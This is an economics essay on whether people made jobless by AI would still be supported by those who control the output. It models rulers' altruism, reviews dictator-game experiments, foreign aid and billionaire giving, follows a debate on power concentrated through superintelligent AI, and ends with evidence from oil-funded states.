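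In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander argues that if the economy grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep people as well off as they are today. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so Alexander expects the world to redistribute that much.

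The argument doesn't require rulers to be especially kind. If output grew a hundredfold, 10,000 rulers who each spent $1 billion a year on themselves would use $10 trillion, less than 0.1 percent of the total. Most rulers would not have to give anything, as long as they let others give. If output reached 1,000 times today's level and rulers who controlled 1 percent of it gave away a tenth of their share, everyone would get about $14,400 a year, as much as an equal split of the whole world's output would provide now.

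Alexander's 1 percent is right if everyone gets today's world average, but an equal share of US output is about $88,000. Giving everyone on Earth that much would still be cheap after hundredfold growth, at about 6 percent of world output. The figure for charity is also accurate. Americans gave $617 billion in 2025, or about 2 percent of GDP (Giving USA, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, 2026). But $152 billion of this went to religion, and only $33 billion, about 0.1 percent of GDP, went to international affairs. If the excluded population is mostly foreign, the 0.1 percent is the better guide.

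Alexander's claim, written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a permanent underclass, is narrower than it sounds. Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the economy has grown, possibly for longer than their savings last. Alexander also considers coups and rule by a few technology oligarchs serious dangers, though more to democracy and freedom than to anyone's income.

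### Ending extreme poverty is already cheap

Extreme poverty would probably be over if low cost were enough to end it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of lifting people out of poverty with cash, using household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. Reducing the poverty rate there from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the resulting reduction in poor people's total shortfall below the poverty line, because nobody running a program can tell exactly who is poor and by how much. But it is only 19 percent of the cost of paying everyone a basic income.

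The cost is about 0.3 percent of global output, or roughly $318 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. American billionaires' wealth grew by more than four times that amount in 2025. Rich countries' foreign aid for all purposes, including refugees and the war in Ukraine, fell 23 percent that year to $174 billion (OECD 2026).

Indifference may not be the only reason that rich people and governments haven't ended extreme poverty. Some doubt that the money would reach the poor, and others think economic growth will do more good than cash. Such doubts might fade if AI could deliver the money reliably. Still, nobody has paid to end extreme poverty, even though the cost is already well below the 1 percent that Alexander expects people to give.

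### What else rulers could do with the money

Rulers will compare supporting people with whatever else they could do with the same resources. To see how much this matters, suppose the rulers can divide output however they like and nobody can threaten them. Let R be everything they consume, including what they spend on armies or spaceships. If each of the N other people consumes c, total output is Y = R + Nc.

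Suppose they mainly want personal comfort. A second palace adds less than the first, and a standard way to express this is with a logarithm, written ln, which rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. The rulers choose R and c to make this as large as possible:

ln R + A ln c

The rulers' altruism weight, A, measures how much they value other people's welfare relative to their own. If A is 0.003, they would give up about 0.003 percent of their own consumption to raise everyone else's by 1 percent. The rulers consume R in total, and each of the N excluded people consumes c. An extra dollar is worth 1/R to the rulers if they keep it and A/(Nc) if they give it away. They stop giving when the two are equal, at Nc = A × R. The excluded population then gets A dollars for every dollar the rulers consume, which is A/(1+A) of output.

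This share doesn't depend on how rich the economy is, so people's incomes grow as fast as output. Foreign aid gives a rough value for A. Rich countries gave 0.34 percent of their national income in 2024 and 0.26 percent in 2025, according to the OECD, so A would be about 0.003 if rulers were as generous as those countries. If output were 100 times today's, that would give each person about $4,300 a year, and reaching $10,000 would take an A of about 0.007. If output were 1,000 times today's, giving each person $500,000 a year would take an A of about 0.036, twelve times the foreign aid value.

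People may also have some income of their own, which c includes. If they already earned $5,000, rulers content for them to have $4,300 would add nothing.

Now suppose that rulers always have a use for more resources and that the last dollar is as valuable to them as the first. They maximize

R + B ln c

where B is an amount of money that reflects how much they care about everyone else. Raising everyone's income by a dollar costs them N dollars, and they value the improvement at B/c. They stop when these are equal, which gives c = B/N. Output has dropped out of the formula. As long as output is larger than B, the rulers spend B on other people and keep all further growth.

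The table compares the two kinds of rulers using A = 0.003 and B = $354 billion, which make both kinds equally generous at today's output.

| World output compared with today | Yearly consumption per person if rulers want comfort | Yearly consumption per person if rulers always want more resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $43 | $43 |
| 100 | $4,300 | $43 |
| 1,000 | $43,000 | $43 |
| 1,000,000 | $43 million | $43 |

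Nobody could live on $43 a year. The two groups of rulers would be indistinguishable today by how much they gave, but after enough growth one group would make everyone rich and the other would let anyone without an income starve.

Military rivalry could make rulers behave like the second group. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts a race among everyone who has factories that can build more factories, because anyone who grew more slowly would soon be at a huge disadvantage. A ruler in such a race might want to be generous but believe they needed the money for defense. An enforceable agreement between the rivals could ease this pressure, since neither would fall behind the other if both spent 1 percent of output on their people.

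Settling space could have the same effect, because each new star system is as useful as the last to someone who wants to fill them all. The wish to live longer might too. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 reply to a scenario in which people own galaxies, argues that luxuries soon lose their appeal but extra years of life may never do so. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could keep their owner alive for about a thousand times as long.

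Most rulers would have several aims, and everyone else's living standards would depend on how the rulers used each additional dollar. Comfort would be cheap in a very rich economy. Once the rulers had enough of it themselves, they would choose between giving and spending on projects such as armies or star systems. If further spending on those projects never became less valuable to them, transfers would stop growing.

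### Rulers who want to be ahead

A ruler with a positional preference wants to have more than others, whatever the absolute amount. If rulers care only about how many times richer they are than everyone else, they gain whenever everyone else gets less, so they will push what others get down to the minimum they can tolerate. That minimum might depend on how much they dislike seeing people starve. If it were $1,100 a year, enough for a bare living, providing it for everyone would cost less than 0.1 percent of output after the economy had grown a hundredfold. People would still get only $1,100 after the economy had grown another tenfold.

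Rulers don't have to care mainly about status for this to happen. Suppose that they want comfort and are slightly altruistic, but also attach a small weight S to their lead over everyone else:

ln R + A ln c + S ln(R/c)

The excluded population's share is then (A − S)/(1 + A). With A at 0.003 and S at 0.002, each person would get about $1,400 a year at 100 times today's output, instead of $4,300. If S were 0.003 or more, they would get the minimum. The argument from abundance relies on rulers acting on a faint wish to help because it costs them almost nothing, but acting on a faint wish to look down on people would cost them just as little.

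Some discussions of AI and wealth assume that status will matter a great deal. In the comments on the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies*, one person quotes a scenario in which everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses are further out of reach than ever and even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AI systems. Another commenter thinks being a trillionaire would mean nothing to someone who could rule everything.

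If the rulers care only about their rank among other rulers, a tax that took the same percentage from all of them would leave the ranking unchanged, and they might even compete to be known as generous. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2025), Alexander imagined plutocrats who became god-kings of separate planets and had to attract subjects, probably by offering them a better life. That would raise c, but only if people could move between planets and the god-kings preferred them to the made-to-order descendants Alexander also imagined.

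### Whether rulers count people one by one

So far, we have assumed that rulers treat everyone else as a single cause, like a charity that gets a fixed share of a budget. They might instead care a little about each person separately. If a single ruler gives each person weight a, the population's total weight A is a × N, where N is the number of people. With 8.2 billion people, A can be very large even if a is small.

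If that ruler valued each other person's welfare a millionth as much as their own, A would be 8,200. The ruler would give away 99.99 percent of output and keep about $14 billion a year at today's output, while everyone else would get about $14,400 each. A group of 10,000 rulers with the same weights would give away 45 percent of output. Each ruler would have $6.5 billion a year, and everyone else would get a millionth of that, or $6,500 each.

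By the same arithmetic, a single ruler with an A of 0.003 for the whole population would value each person's welfare at less than a trillionth of the ruler's own. Hardly anyone would treat a person standing in front of them that way. People who give 0.3 percent of their income probably don't multiply a value per person by the number of people, but think of the poor as one cause among several and would give about the same amount if there were twice as many poor people.

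Counting people separately would also help them if rulers always wanted more resources. Each person would get a fixed amount however large the population was, so the rulers' total spending would rise with the number of people. The amount per person would still not grow with output. If rulers wanted to be richer than each person separately, that desire would grow with the population just as their altruism did, and people would gain nothing from being counted separately.

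The population might not stay at 8.2 billion. If rulers set aside a fixed share of output for everyone else, doubling the population would halve what each person got. Alexander points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let one person have thousands or millions of children, so anyone who promised an income to everybody would also have to limit how many children people could have.

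## How generous people with power are to those who can give nothing back

If rulers mainly want comfort, everyone else's share of output depends only on the rulers' altruism weight. The value used so far, 0.003, comes from foreign aid, but some experiments give values hundreds of times larger. Nobody can test people who command automated armies, so the evidence comes from experiments in which students divided a few dollars or millionaires divided a hundred euros, and from what governments and billionaires give to strangers each year.

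### Dividing money with a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and asks how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers on the game in *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011). Dictators gave away 28 percent of the money on average. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything.

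We can turn such a share into an altruism weight. A ruler who wants comfort gives away A/(1+A) of the total, so

A = share given / share kept

With 28 percent given and 72 percent kept, A is about 0.39, or 130 times the foreign aid value.

In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was 40 percent and that recipients refused 16 percent of offers. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game*, a later and somewhat larger collection, put the average offer at 42.3 percent.

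People offer 40 percent in ultimatum games, but some of that must be caution, because most recipients reject offers of a fifth or less. In dictator games, where recipients have no veto, they get 28 percent. The gap of 12 percentage points, or 30 percent of the ultimatum offer, is a rough measure of that caution. *Social preferences across different populations* compares 144 dictator game results with 96 ultimatum game results under similar rules, and finds that the gap is harder to detect in poorer countries.

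It would be a mistake to conclude that people who lose their bargaining power will keep 70 percent of what they had. A player who refuses an offer gives up a few dollars and costs the other player everything. Few workers or taxpayers have ever had a veto that cheap and that strong. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that people offered a smaller share when there was more money to divide, and a very rich economy has a lot to divide. (That may be because few people will turn down even a small share of a large sum, so it is better evidence about bargaining than about kindness.)

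A study of rich people is useful here because students are not much like rulers. For *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank and gave them €100 to divide. The millionaires gave about 71 percent to people on low incomes when they had full power over the split, and offered about 64 percent when the recipient could refuse. They were less generous to other millionaires.

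By the formula, the millionaires' altruism weight is about 2.4, which can't describe how they live. Someone who cared that much about a poor stranger's welfare would give away most of the million, because each €71 barely changes what either person can consume, and the reason for giving the first €71 would still apply to the next. The millionaires gave away most of the experimenter's money but kept their own. The same problem affects every dictator game. Students also have savings and future earnings, but they apply separate rules to the $10 on the table.

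### When the dictator can also take

Experimenters helped clarify those rules by changing the dictator's options. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. In the ordinary version, the dictator could give the other player any part of the extra $5. In a second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the other player, and in a third, up to $5. The fourth version also allowed the dictator to take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

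The first two columns of numbers below are List's. The last two are calculated from these and show how much of the money the dictator could allocate ended up with the recipient. In the third version, for example, the dictator could decide who got $10 (the extra $5 and the recipient's own $5), and the average recipient ended up with $2.52 of it.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave anything | Average transfer | Recipient's share of the money within reach, average | Recipient's share, median |
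|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 | 27% | 20% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 | 22% | 17% |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 | 25% | 5% |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 | 40% | 50% |

Dictators give much less once they can also take money from the stranger. A dictator with a fixed concern for the stranger should have given the same amount whether or not taking was allowed, since the option to take $1 doesn't affect someone who wants to give $1. Nicholas Bardsley had seen giving drop in a similar experiment, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

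The effect is probably real, although the groups are small. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, repeated the comparison with Czech students, and the share who gave fell from 64 to 42 percent. They also cite a 2013 replication in which it fell from 74 to 34 percent. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, found a large effect after recoding the studies in Engel's meta-analysis. Engel had found no significant effect, which they traced to how he had coded the studies.

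The average share of the money within reach hardly changes, though, staying between 22 and 27 percent in the first three versions. On average, the dictators seem to have left the other player about a quarter of whatever they controlled, including money they could take from that player. Recipients still ended up with much less when dictators could take. They went home with $6.33 on average when the dictator could only give, and $2.52 when the dictator could take everything they had.

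The average also hides how much the dictators differed. In the third version, the median dictator took $4.50 of the recipient's $5, which implies an altruism weight of about 0.05. The average is higher because a minority left the recipient a good deal. A country ruled by one person gets one draw from this group, with an even chance that the ruler's weight is 0.05 or lower. That is quite different from being certain to get a ruler with a weight of 0.34, which is what a 25 percent share implies.

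List attributes the collapse to social norms. Giving nothing is the meanest option when people can only give, but it looks decent when they could take $5 instead. The Czech experiment supports this. Abraham and Krčál asked the dictators what they thought the recipients expected. Dictators who could only give thought recipients expected to receive about €1, while those who could take thought recipients expected to lose about €0.70. Abraham and Krčál also let recipients choose whether to enter the game, to see if this made dictators' behavior steadier. In that version, allowing dictators to take reduced the share who gave only from 50 to 43 percent, but with about 36 dictators in each group, they could not show that the drop was really smaller than before.

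The fourth version, in which both players earned their money, is the most relevant to people whom the economy no longer needs. Of the 47 dictators, 66 percent neither gave nor took, and only 3 gave anything. Most dictators respected the other player's earnings as well as their own. An excluded population without wages has no recent earnings, while its rulers may well feel that they earned what their machines produce. Such rulers would have the same reason not to give, but might see no earnings that they should not take.

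Property might help for the same reason. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments and found that dictators leave recipients more when the recipient starts with the money and the dictator can only take it. The possible outcomes are often the same as in the ordinary game, but people find it harder to take $5 from someone than not to give it. People who held land or shares in their own name might do better than people who received the same income as a grant, as long as the rulers accepted their ownership.

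But this reluctance weakens as the possible gain grows. Nearly twice as many of List's dictators took the maximum when it was $5 as when it was $1. Some people will evidently pass up $1 to avoid feeling like a thief, but not $5. A reluctance worth a few dollars would not protect anyone when millions are at stake in each decision.

### What governments and billionaires give

Real giving comes out of money that people regard as their own, and no one presents them with a list of options. Rich countries' aid had fallen to 0.26 percent of national income by 2025, which implies an altruism weight of 0.0026. The United States shut its main aid agency, USAID, in July 2025. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, with much of the cut in 2026.

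Countries of similar wealth differ a lot in how much foreign aid they give. In 2024 Norway gave 1.02 percent of its national income and the United States gave 0.22 percent, according to the OECD. That is nearly a fivefold difference in the altruism weight, so it matters a good deal whose values the ruling group shares.

Aid figures overstate altruism in some ways. About 13 percent of aid in 2024 was spent on refugees inside the donor countries. Some of the rest buys influence, and people who can give nothing back would not get that part. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent when the country held a rotating seat, and so a vote, on the UN Security Council.

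In another way, aid understates A, because the people who receive it usually have some income already, and the formula counts that too. Suppose that all $174 billion of aid in 2025 went to the 800 million poorest people, and that they each had about $1,000 from their own work. They would consume roughly $1 trillion in total, compared with national incomes of $67 trillion in the donor countries, so A would be about 0.015. This estimate is high, because much of the aid goes to people who are better off than that or never reaches an individual household. But 0.0026 is probably too low for a population that would starve without help.

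Private giving abroad is smaller still. Americans give about 0.1 percent of GDP to international affairs, which implies a weight of 0.001. They might give more if their government gave nothing.

Billionaires are a closer match for a small ruling group. The fifty Americans who gave the most to charity in 2024 gave $16.2 billion, by the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*'s count. Even if billionaires gave all of it, that was 0.24 percent of the $6.7 trillion American billionaires owned at the end of that year. Gifts from billionaires outside the top fifty would raise this share somewhat. Over the following year, American billionaires' wealth grew by more than 80 times the $16.2 billion.

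Measured against billionaires' wealth, their gifts imply a weight of 0.0024. But the formula compares gifts with what rulers consume, and billionaires consume little of what they own. If they spent 1 percent of their wealth on themselves each year, the weight would be 0.24. They keep the rest invested. They seem more like people who always have a use for more resources than people who want comfort and care very little about others. If so, their giving would not keep up with growth.

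Tax breaks make billionaires' gifts look more generous than they are, since a donor who can deduct a gift at a 37 percent tax rate pays 63 cents of each dollar. Large donors also favor universities and hospitals near home over poor strangers. But yearly figures understate the generosity of people who plan to give late in life. Bill Gates said in May 2025 that he would give away virtually all his wealth by the end of 2045. A ruler who expected to live for centuries might put off giving for much longer.

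Support for people who could neither work nor vote is a better guide than pensions, though pensions are far larger. Rich countries spend about 8 percent of GDP on pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. If this were altruism, the weight would be nearly 0.09. But pensioners vote, in many countries more than the young do. They also paid contributions on the promise of a pension, and the workers who pay now expect to be old themselves. A ruling group that does not hold real elections, and will never join the excluded population, has none of these reasons. English parish relief in 1696, which went mostly to people who could neither work nor vote, gives a weight of about 0.01. Even so, the farmers and shopkeepers who paid for it knew these people by name, and some of their own widows would come to need it.

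The table turns each figure into a yearly income per person, assuming that output is 100 times today's, that rulers want comfort, and that they treat everyone else as one recipient.

| Evidence | Altruism weight | Yearly income per person | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch millionaires dividing €100 | 2.4 | $1.0 million | Much too high, because the sum was trivial to them |
| Average dictator game | 0.39 | $400,000 | Too high, because the money was a windfall and giving was expected |
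| Median dictator who could take $5 | 0.05 | $72,000 | Unclear, because the money was still a windfall but taking seemed allowed |
| Parish relief, 1696 | 0.01 | $14,000 | Too high for strangers |
| Foreign aid, 2025 | 0.0026 | $3,700 | Inflated by strategic motives, but ignores recipients' own income |
| American billionaires' gifts compared with their wealth | 0.0024 | $3,500 | Ignores gifts planned for later, and much goes to institutions near home |
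| American gifts to international affairs | 0.001 | $1,400 | Too low if donors leave the job to government |

The bottom half of the table deserves more weight because it covers people who gave from their own resources to large groups, as rulers would have to do. A central value of 0.003 still seems reasonable, with a range from about 0.001 to 0.02. At 100 times today's output, even 0.001 would keep everyone just above a bare living, and 0.02 would give each person $28,000 a year. The experiments are a reason not to rule out much higher values, because the Dutch millionaires show how people may behave when a sum means nothing to them. A ruler might give just as easily if supporting a whole population came to seem as small an expense as €100 does to a millionaire.

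Some people give less than these figures suggest. More than a third of the dictators in Engel's data gave nothing. In the Czech experiment, 32 to 50 percent, depending on the version, chose whatever paid them the most. An average weight of 0.003 could mean that every possible ruler gives a little, or that a third of them let people starve.

### Whether secure power makes people kinder

All of this evidence comes from people who face rivals, old age and the law. A ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any person, might face none of them. Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that such a ruler would probably become better over time. The essay grew out of a debate on LessWrong with cousin_it, who thinks that elites with powerful AI would mistreat everyone else. The two still disagreed after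 exchanging drafts for a month, but both would prefer that nobody build such AI yet.

Herd starts from the claim that most people are basically good, meaning they wish others well more than they wish them harm. Herd attributes the terrible things past rulers did to competition, greed and ignorance. Kings who lost power could expect to be killed along with their families, so they struck first. Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have ruined the nobles, and Herd says some of the worst treatment came from landowners facing bankruptcy. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congo for rubber.

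According to Herd, ignorance killed more people under dictatorships than malice did, with famines caused by bad management taking at least ten times as many lives. Herd gives the example of a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years, and killed himself. A competent AI would have warned Khrushchev that output would collapse.

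A ruler who could produce anything, had no rivals and got honest advice would have none of these motives left. Only the ruler's own wishes would remain, and Herd thinks a slight preference for other people's happiness would then be enough, because the ruler would give up almost nothing by acting on it. Herd also expects years of safety and of arguing with critics to improve the ruler further. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control. Herd admits that these are guesses, and that the account of serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models about it.

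cousin_it reads the same history differently. Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference, but his power over each group can. He ruled Belgium under a constitution and the Congo as his private property. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labor and treated them no better for it. (Herd answers that it wanted their land, which a ruler with superintelligence would not have to take from anyone.) And if a ruler did want company or admiration, cousin_it asks why ordinary people should be the ones to benefit, when the ruler could create new beings that were more pleasing.

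The Belgian comparison is good evidence that checks on power matter, but it doesn't separate the effects of power from those of greed. Leopold had less power over Belgians than over the Congolese, and also less to gain from abusing them. Separating the two effects would take a ruler with complete power and nothing to gain, and Herd argues that there has never been one. This makes Herd's claim that security improves people hard to refute, as a reader of the essay complained, comparing it to the excuse that real dictatorship "has never been tried". It also leaves the claim without historical support.

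Dictator games test this generosity on a small scale. The dictator is anonymous and has no rival, and nobody can retaliate. In List's third version, the median dictator took $4.50, nine-tenths of what a stranger had. Herd could fairly reply that this sum mattered to a student in 2005, whereas someone who owned a galaxy wouldn't miss the resources needed to feed a population. The evidence from Dutch millionaires supports this reply. So Herd and cousin_it disagree partly about whether resources ever stop mattering to rulers. cousin_it thinks they don't, because competition can use up any amount of them, and rulers who spend on their people will lose to rulers who don't. Herd expects any such contest to be short. If it ends with one winner, Herd's argument applies from then on, but the people whom the rivals neglected have to survive until then.

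The reader who complained also argued that most people pass up daily chances to rob someone weaker, and that a person who tortures for profit is not a good person in a bad situation, because good people resist that sort of temptation. Herd answers that people do not divide neatly into good and bad, and that a ruler needs only more empathy than sadism for the average outcome to be good. That does not seem to be enough, because a ruler with slightly more empathy than sadism might still care more about being admired or about some grand project, and even a small wish to be ahead of others can cancel a small wish to help them.

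Ruthless people may also be more likely to gain power. Herd accepts this, but thinks that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic toward most others, and that people also rise by being trustworthy and winning broad support. If 1 person in 100 were that sadistic, and such people were ten times as likely as others to reach the top, a sole ruler would have about a 9 percent chance of being one of them, near the upper end of Herd's range. Trustworthiness helps most when a leader needs many supporters, so an automated army would make it less useful and could raise that chance.

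A group of ten rulers drawn the same way would have a 62 percent chance of including at least one such person. Herd still thinks a small group is safer than one ruler, because its members would settle on roughly the average of their wishes, as long as none of them could gain from a power struggle. That condition matters because the most ruthless member would be the most likely to start a struggle.

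Herd's figure of 1 to 10 percent covers only rulers who would do something horrible. It leaves out those who would do nothing, though an indifferent ruler may be as deadly as a cruel one to someone with no income. Herd says that few people give exactly zero to charity, but many give exactly zero in a dictator game.

In another reply, a commenter argues that people often improve because something in their lives has gone wrong, so a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel the need. The commenter compares such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for, and doubts that the child would grow into a good adult. Herd hopes that the ruler will at some point ask the AI for advice on living well. But the ruler might first ask for a change to their own mind that removed any wish to reconsider.

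To put numbers on this objection to Herd's hope, suppose the ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of deciding to treat people well for good. The average wait is then 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If a permanent change for the worse is equally likely each day, the good change comes first only half the time. Anyone who needs the ruler's help to eat cannot wait 27 years. Herd is mainly interested in where things settle after centuries and concedes that the transition could be rough, but most people now alive would spend the rest of their lives in it.

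The AI's advice might not help much either. cousin_it expects rulers to demand AI systems that agree with them, since rulers have always liked advisers who did. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery outright and would remember having asked, which would make self-deception harder, but grants that people avoid those who raise painful subjects and might well tell an AI to stop raising them. Herd expects most people who reflect for long enough to end up caring about everyone's welfare and liberty while reserving plenty for themselves. The commenter who worried about complacency compares this to a Christian expecting everyone to find God eventually.

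Finally, concern for distant strangers may depend on a culture that AI would change. A LessWrong commenter raises this objection to Scott Alexander's prediction that the rich will keep giving, and thinks it is almost a matter of luck whether such altruism lasts. Americans have given about 2 percent of GDP to charity for decades, through large changes in religion, politics and wealth. Foreign aid has been much less stable. It fell by 23 percent in 2025, more than the 9 to 17 percent the OECD had expected in the middle of that year, although the donor countries had not become poorer.

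A slow decline in rulers' altruism might not matter much if the economy grows fast enough. If the weight rulers put on other people's welfare shrank by 5 percent a year, it would halve roughly every 14 years. People's incomes would fall by about 2 percent a year in an economy growing at 3 percent, but they would hardly notice the decline in one that doubled every year. A sudden loss of altruism would be worse, because once the weight reaches zero, no amount of growth would restore the transfers.

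## How people fare on average in states that live on oil

Oil states show how rulers treat their own populations when the government does not need to tax them. A few thousand workers can run an oil field that funds an army and a civil service, so whoever controls the field has less reason to care whether everyone else earns enough to tax.

Economists call income like oil revenue rent, because it comes from controlling something scarce and takes little work from the population. According to *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), Hossein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help produce it, while most only spend it or pass it on. In Nigeria, for example, oil has supplied 70 to 85 percent of government revenue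 since the 1970s, according to *Oil Bonanza and the Composition of Government Expenditure* (Okada and Samreth, 2019). A state that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would fit Beblawi's description fairly well, except that its income could come from within the country.

Oil states only partly match the case of rulers who no longer need people's labor. Most people in oil states still work for a living, and the rulers still need soldiers, police and officials. Oil mainly ends the rulers' need for taxes and leaves most of the other needs on the earlier checklist in place. Rulers who needed nobody might treat people worse. They might also have far more to give, because replacing labor could make a large economy a hundred times larger, which no oil field has ever done.

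### Two opposite predictions

According to rentier state theory, which grew mostly out of research on the Middle East, rulers will spend part of the oil money on everyone. In the tradition of *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book edited by Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, oil leads almost automatically to broad welfare because welfare keeps people politically quiet, a strategy known as mass co-optation. But Mahdavy and Beblawi also thought that a government that didn't need taxes would answer less to its citizens and be less likely to use the money to develop the economy.

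Mathematical models of dictatorship predict that rulers who live on oil will neglect their people. Well-known examples are those of Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier (2004) and of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2009). Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, draw two reasons for this from the models. Healthy and educated workers make an economy grow, but a ruler who lives on oil gets little out of that growth. Educated people are also better at organizing against their rulers, so a ruler who can do without their skills may prefer not to pay for their schooling.

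The two sides agree that oil rulers have little use for people as workers. They disagree about whether people are dangerous enough for rulers to spend money on them, and whether that spending makes them more or less dangerous. In the revolt model, a clinic that people like makes revolt less attractive, but a school that teaches them to organize raises the chance that a revolt succeeds.

### Signs of neglect

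Most of the statistical studies that Eibl and Hertog review support the second prediction. They link oil and other resources to lower spending on health and education, higher child mortality, more HIV and fewer children in secondary school. For example, *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* (Wigley, 2017) followed 167 countries and found that those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths among children under five.

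Hong (2017), in *Does oil hinder social spending?*, found that oil was also associated with lower social spending in dictatorships from 1972 to 2008, especially on education and health. Hong argues that a dictator with oil needs fewer workers and so gains less by investing in them.

China offers a closer test of that explanation. Its city leaders do not face voters, but their careers depend on local growth, which normally requires skilled workers. *How natural resources affect authoritarian leaders' provision of public services* (Hong 2018) found that, among all prefecture-level cities from 1992 to 2010, those rich in minerals provided less education and health care, while services unrelated to the quality of labor did not suffer. If mineral money had simply made officials lazy or corrupt, those other services should have suffered too.

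Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, found a similar pattern across countries. Autocracies that depended on natural resources spent less on education, but there was weak evidence that they spent more on social protection, which includes pensions and benefits. This would fit both theories, because such rulers no longer need to pay to make people productive but still need to keep them content. An excluded population might therefore lose its schools long before it lost its food.

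Okada and Samreth studied how 148 governments spent money after the discovery of a giant oil field (at least 500 million barrels). The timing of such finds is largely luck, so it should have little to do with how a government was already spending. Total government spending later rose relative to GDP, though not in mature democracies. Defense spending also rose relative to GDP. Spending on health, education and social protection showed no clear change, while gasoline subsidies grew in the long term.

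But an unchanged share of GDP can still mean more money. If a government spends 3 percent of GDP on health, and oil raises GDP per person from $2,000 to $2,720, health spending rises from $60 to about $82 per person. The unchanged share is also mildly encouraging because, in the earlier model, people's share stays constant under rulers who want comfort but shrinks under rulers who always want more resources. These governments may not have acted out of altruism, though, since they still needed their people for other things.

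### The missing money in Brazil

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of oil money by comparing them. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares places within Brazil instead. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays royalties of nearly 10 percent of the value of its output, and coastal towns that face an offshore field get some of this money. The rigs are far out at sea and get their workers and equipment from elsewhere, so the revenue takes almost no work from the towns' residents. In 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries, the towns that would later get oil money looked much like other coastal towns after adjusting for geography.

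The study covers 31 areas with offshore oil and 156 coastal areas without any. For each extra real (Brazil's currency, divided into 100 centavos) of oil revenue, the towns reported spending 18 centavos more on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transportation, 10 on health and 5 on transfers to households.

Caselli and Michaels found little sign that any of this reached people. Housing, water and electricity were no better than elsewhere, and more people lived in favelas. More households had their garbage collected, and an extra million reais in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms by 2005, but these results did not hold up when the researchers compared changes over time. In the main comparison, there were no extra hospitals or clinics, and welfare payments were no higher.

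Average household income did not measurably rise either. In the poorest fifth of households, income per person rose by about 10 centavos for each real of extra revenue per person. If the mayors had divided the money equally, every group would have gained a full real.

Caselli and Michaels suspect that officials stole oil money. In March 2008, senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the municipality with the most oil, were accused of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In a local survey in 2004, 66 percent of residents underestimated the town's monthly oil income. People know what they pay in taxes, but they don't see the royalties that pass from oil companies to the town hall, and taxes on AI companies would be just as easy to overlook.

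The evidence is weak partly because much of it comes from two of the 31 areas. Without them, the estimates stay about the same but become very imprecise. Mayors are also not much like dictators. They face elections and the federal police, which should make them steal less, but they may have only a few years to steal. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) found that in countries that are not democracies, oil harms children's survival most when leaders do not expect to last. Such leaders spend the money on their supporters. A ruler whom AI had made secure might be in less of a hurry, but security alone would not make the ruler generous.

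### Countries before and after oil

Studies that compare countries before and after they struck oil have more favorable results. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), by the economist Brock Smith, covers 17 countries that had almost no resource wealth in 1950 but a good deal of it later. Botswana got it from diamonds. The other 16 got it from oil or gas, and their annual production rose from less than one barrel per person to more than 10. Smith compared the 17 with countries that stayed poor in resources, allowing for region-wide changes.

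Using recent discoveries avoids confusing the effects of resource income with those of colonial rule. European powers ran some resource-rich colonies, such as the Belgian Congo, especially brutally, and those countries might be poor today for that reason even if their present mineral income did them no harm.

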